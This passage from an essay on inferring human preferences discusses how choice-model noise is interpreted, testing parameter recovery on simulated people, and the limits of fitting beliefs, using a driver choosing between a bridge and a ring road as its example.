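Separating the sources of noise should also carry over to preference learning. Many models of human choice use a single temperature parameter for all randomness. On the 27 percent of days when the driver takes the bridge, they may be choosing carelessly, or they may have heard on the radio that the bridge is clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists use the second interpretation, in which people respond to things that they can observe and the researcher can't. Machine learning researchers arrive at the same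 formula for the choice probabilities by giving the agent a preference for randomness. A developer can't tell from the formula which interpretation is right, but the difference matters because a system should correct a careless choice and not one based on information that the system lacks.

Parameter recovery is also easy to adopt. Before trusting an inferred preference, developers can test whether the method recovers the known preferences and false beliefs of simulated people, including some who don't fit the model, such as a driver who takes the ring road out of habit.

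Other parts of the approach don't transfer yet. In a tracking task, the researcher knows the true state and exactly what appeared on the screen. A route planner may have better traffic data than the driver, but it has no record of what the driver has heard from friends or remembers from last winter. The fitted models are also small. Even Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for the believed dynamics in their continuous tasks, and they say that more would require better ways to constrain the fit. Each added belief gives the model another way to explain behavior that may actually come from a preference.

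Most of these tasks last seconds or minutes, and the fits treat beliefs as fixed. But people who navigated to vanished targets lost most of their bias within 50 trials with feedback, and a driver who takes the bridge now and then will gradually learn how often it jams. Advice from a system also changes people's beliefs, so a model fitted before the advice may be wrong afterwards. But a system that can talk to people doesn't have to infer everything from their behavior. It can tell the driver how often the bridge jams and see whether their choices change. If they still take the ring road, they probably do dislike the bridge, unless they don't trust the system's figures.
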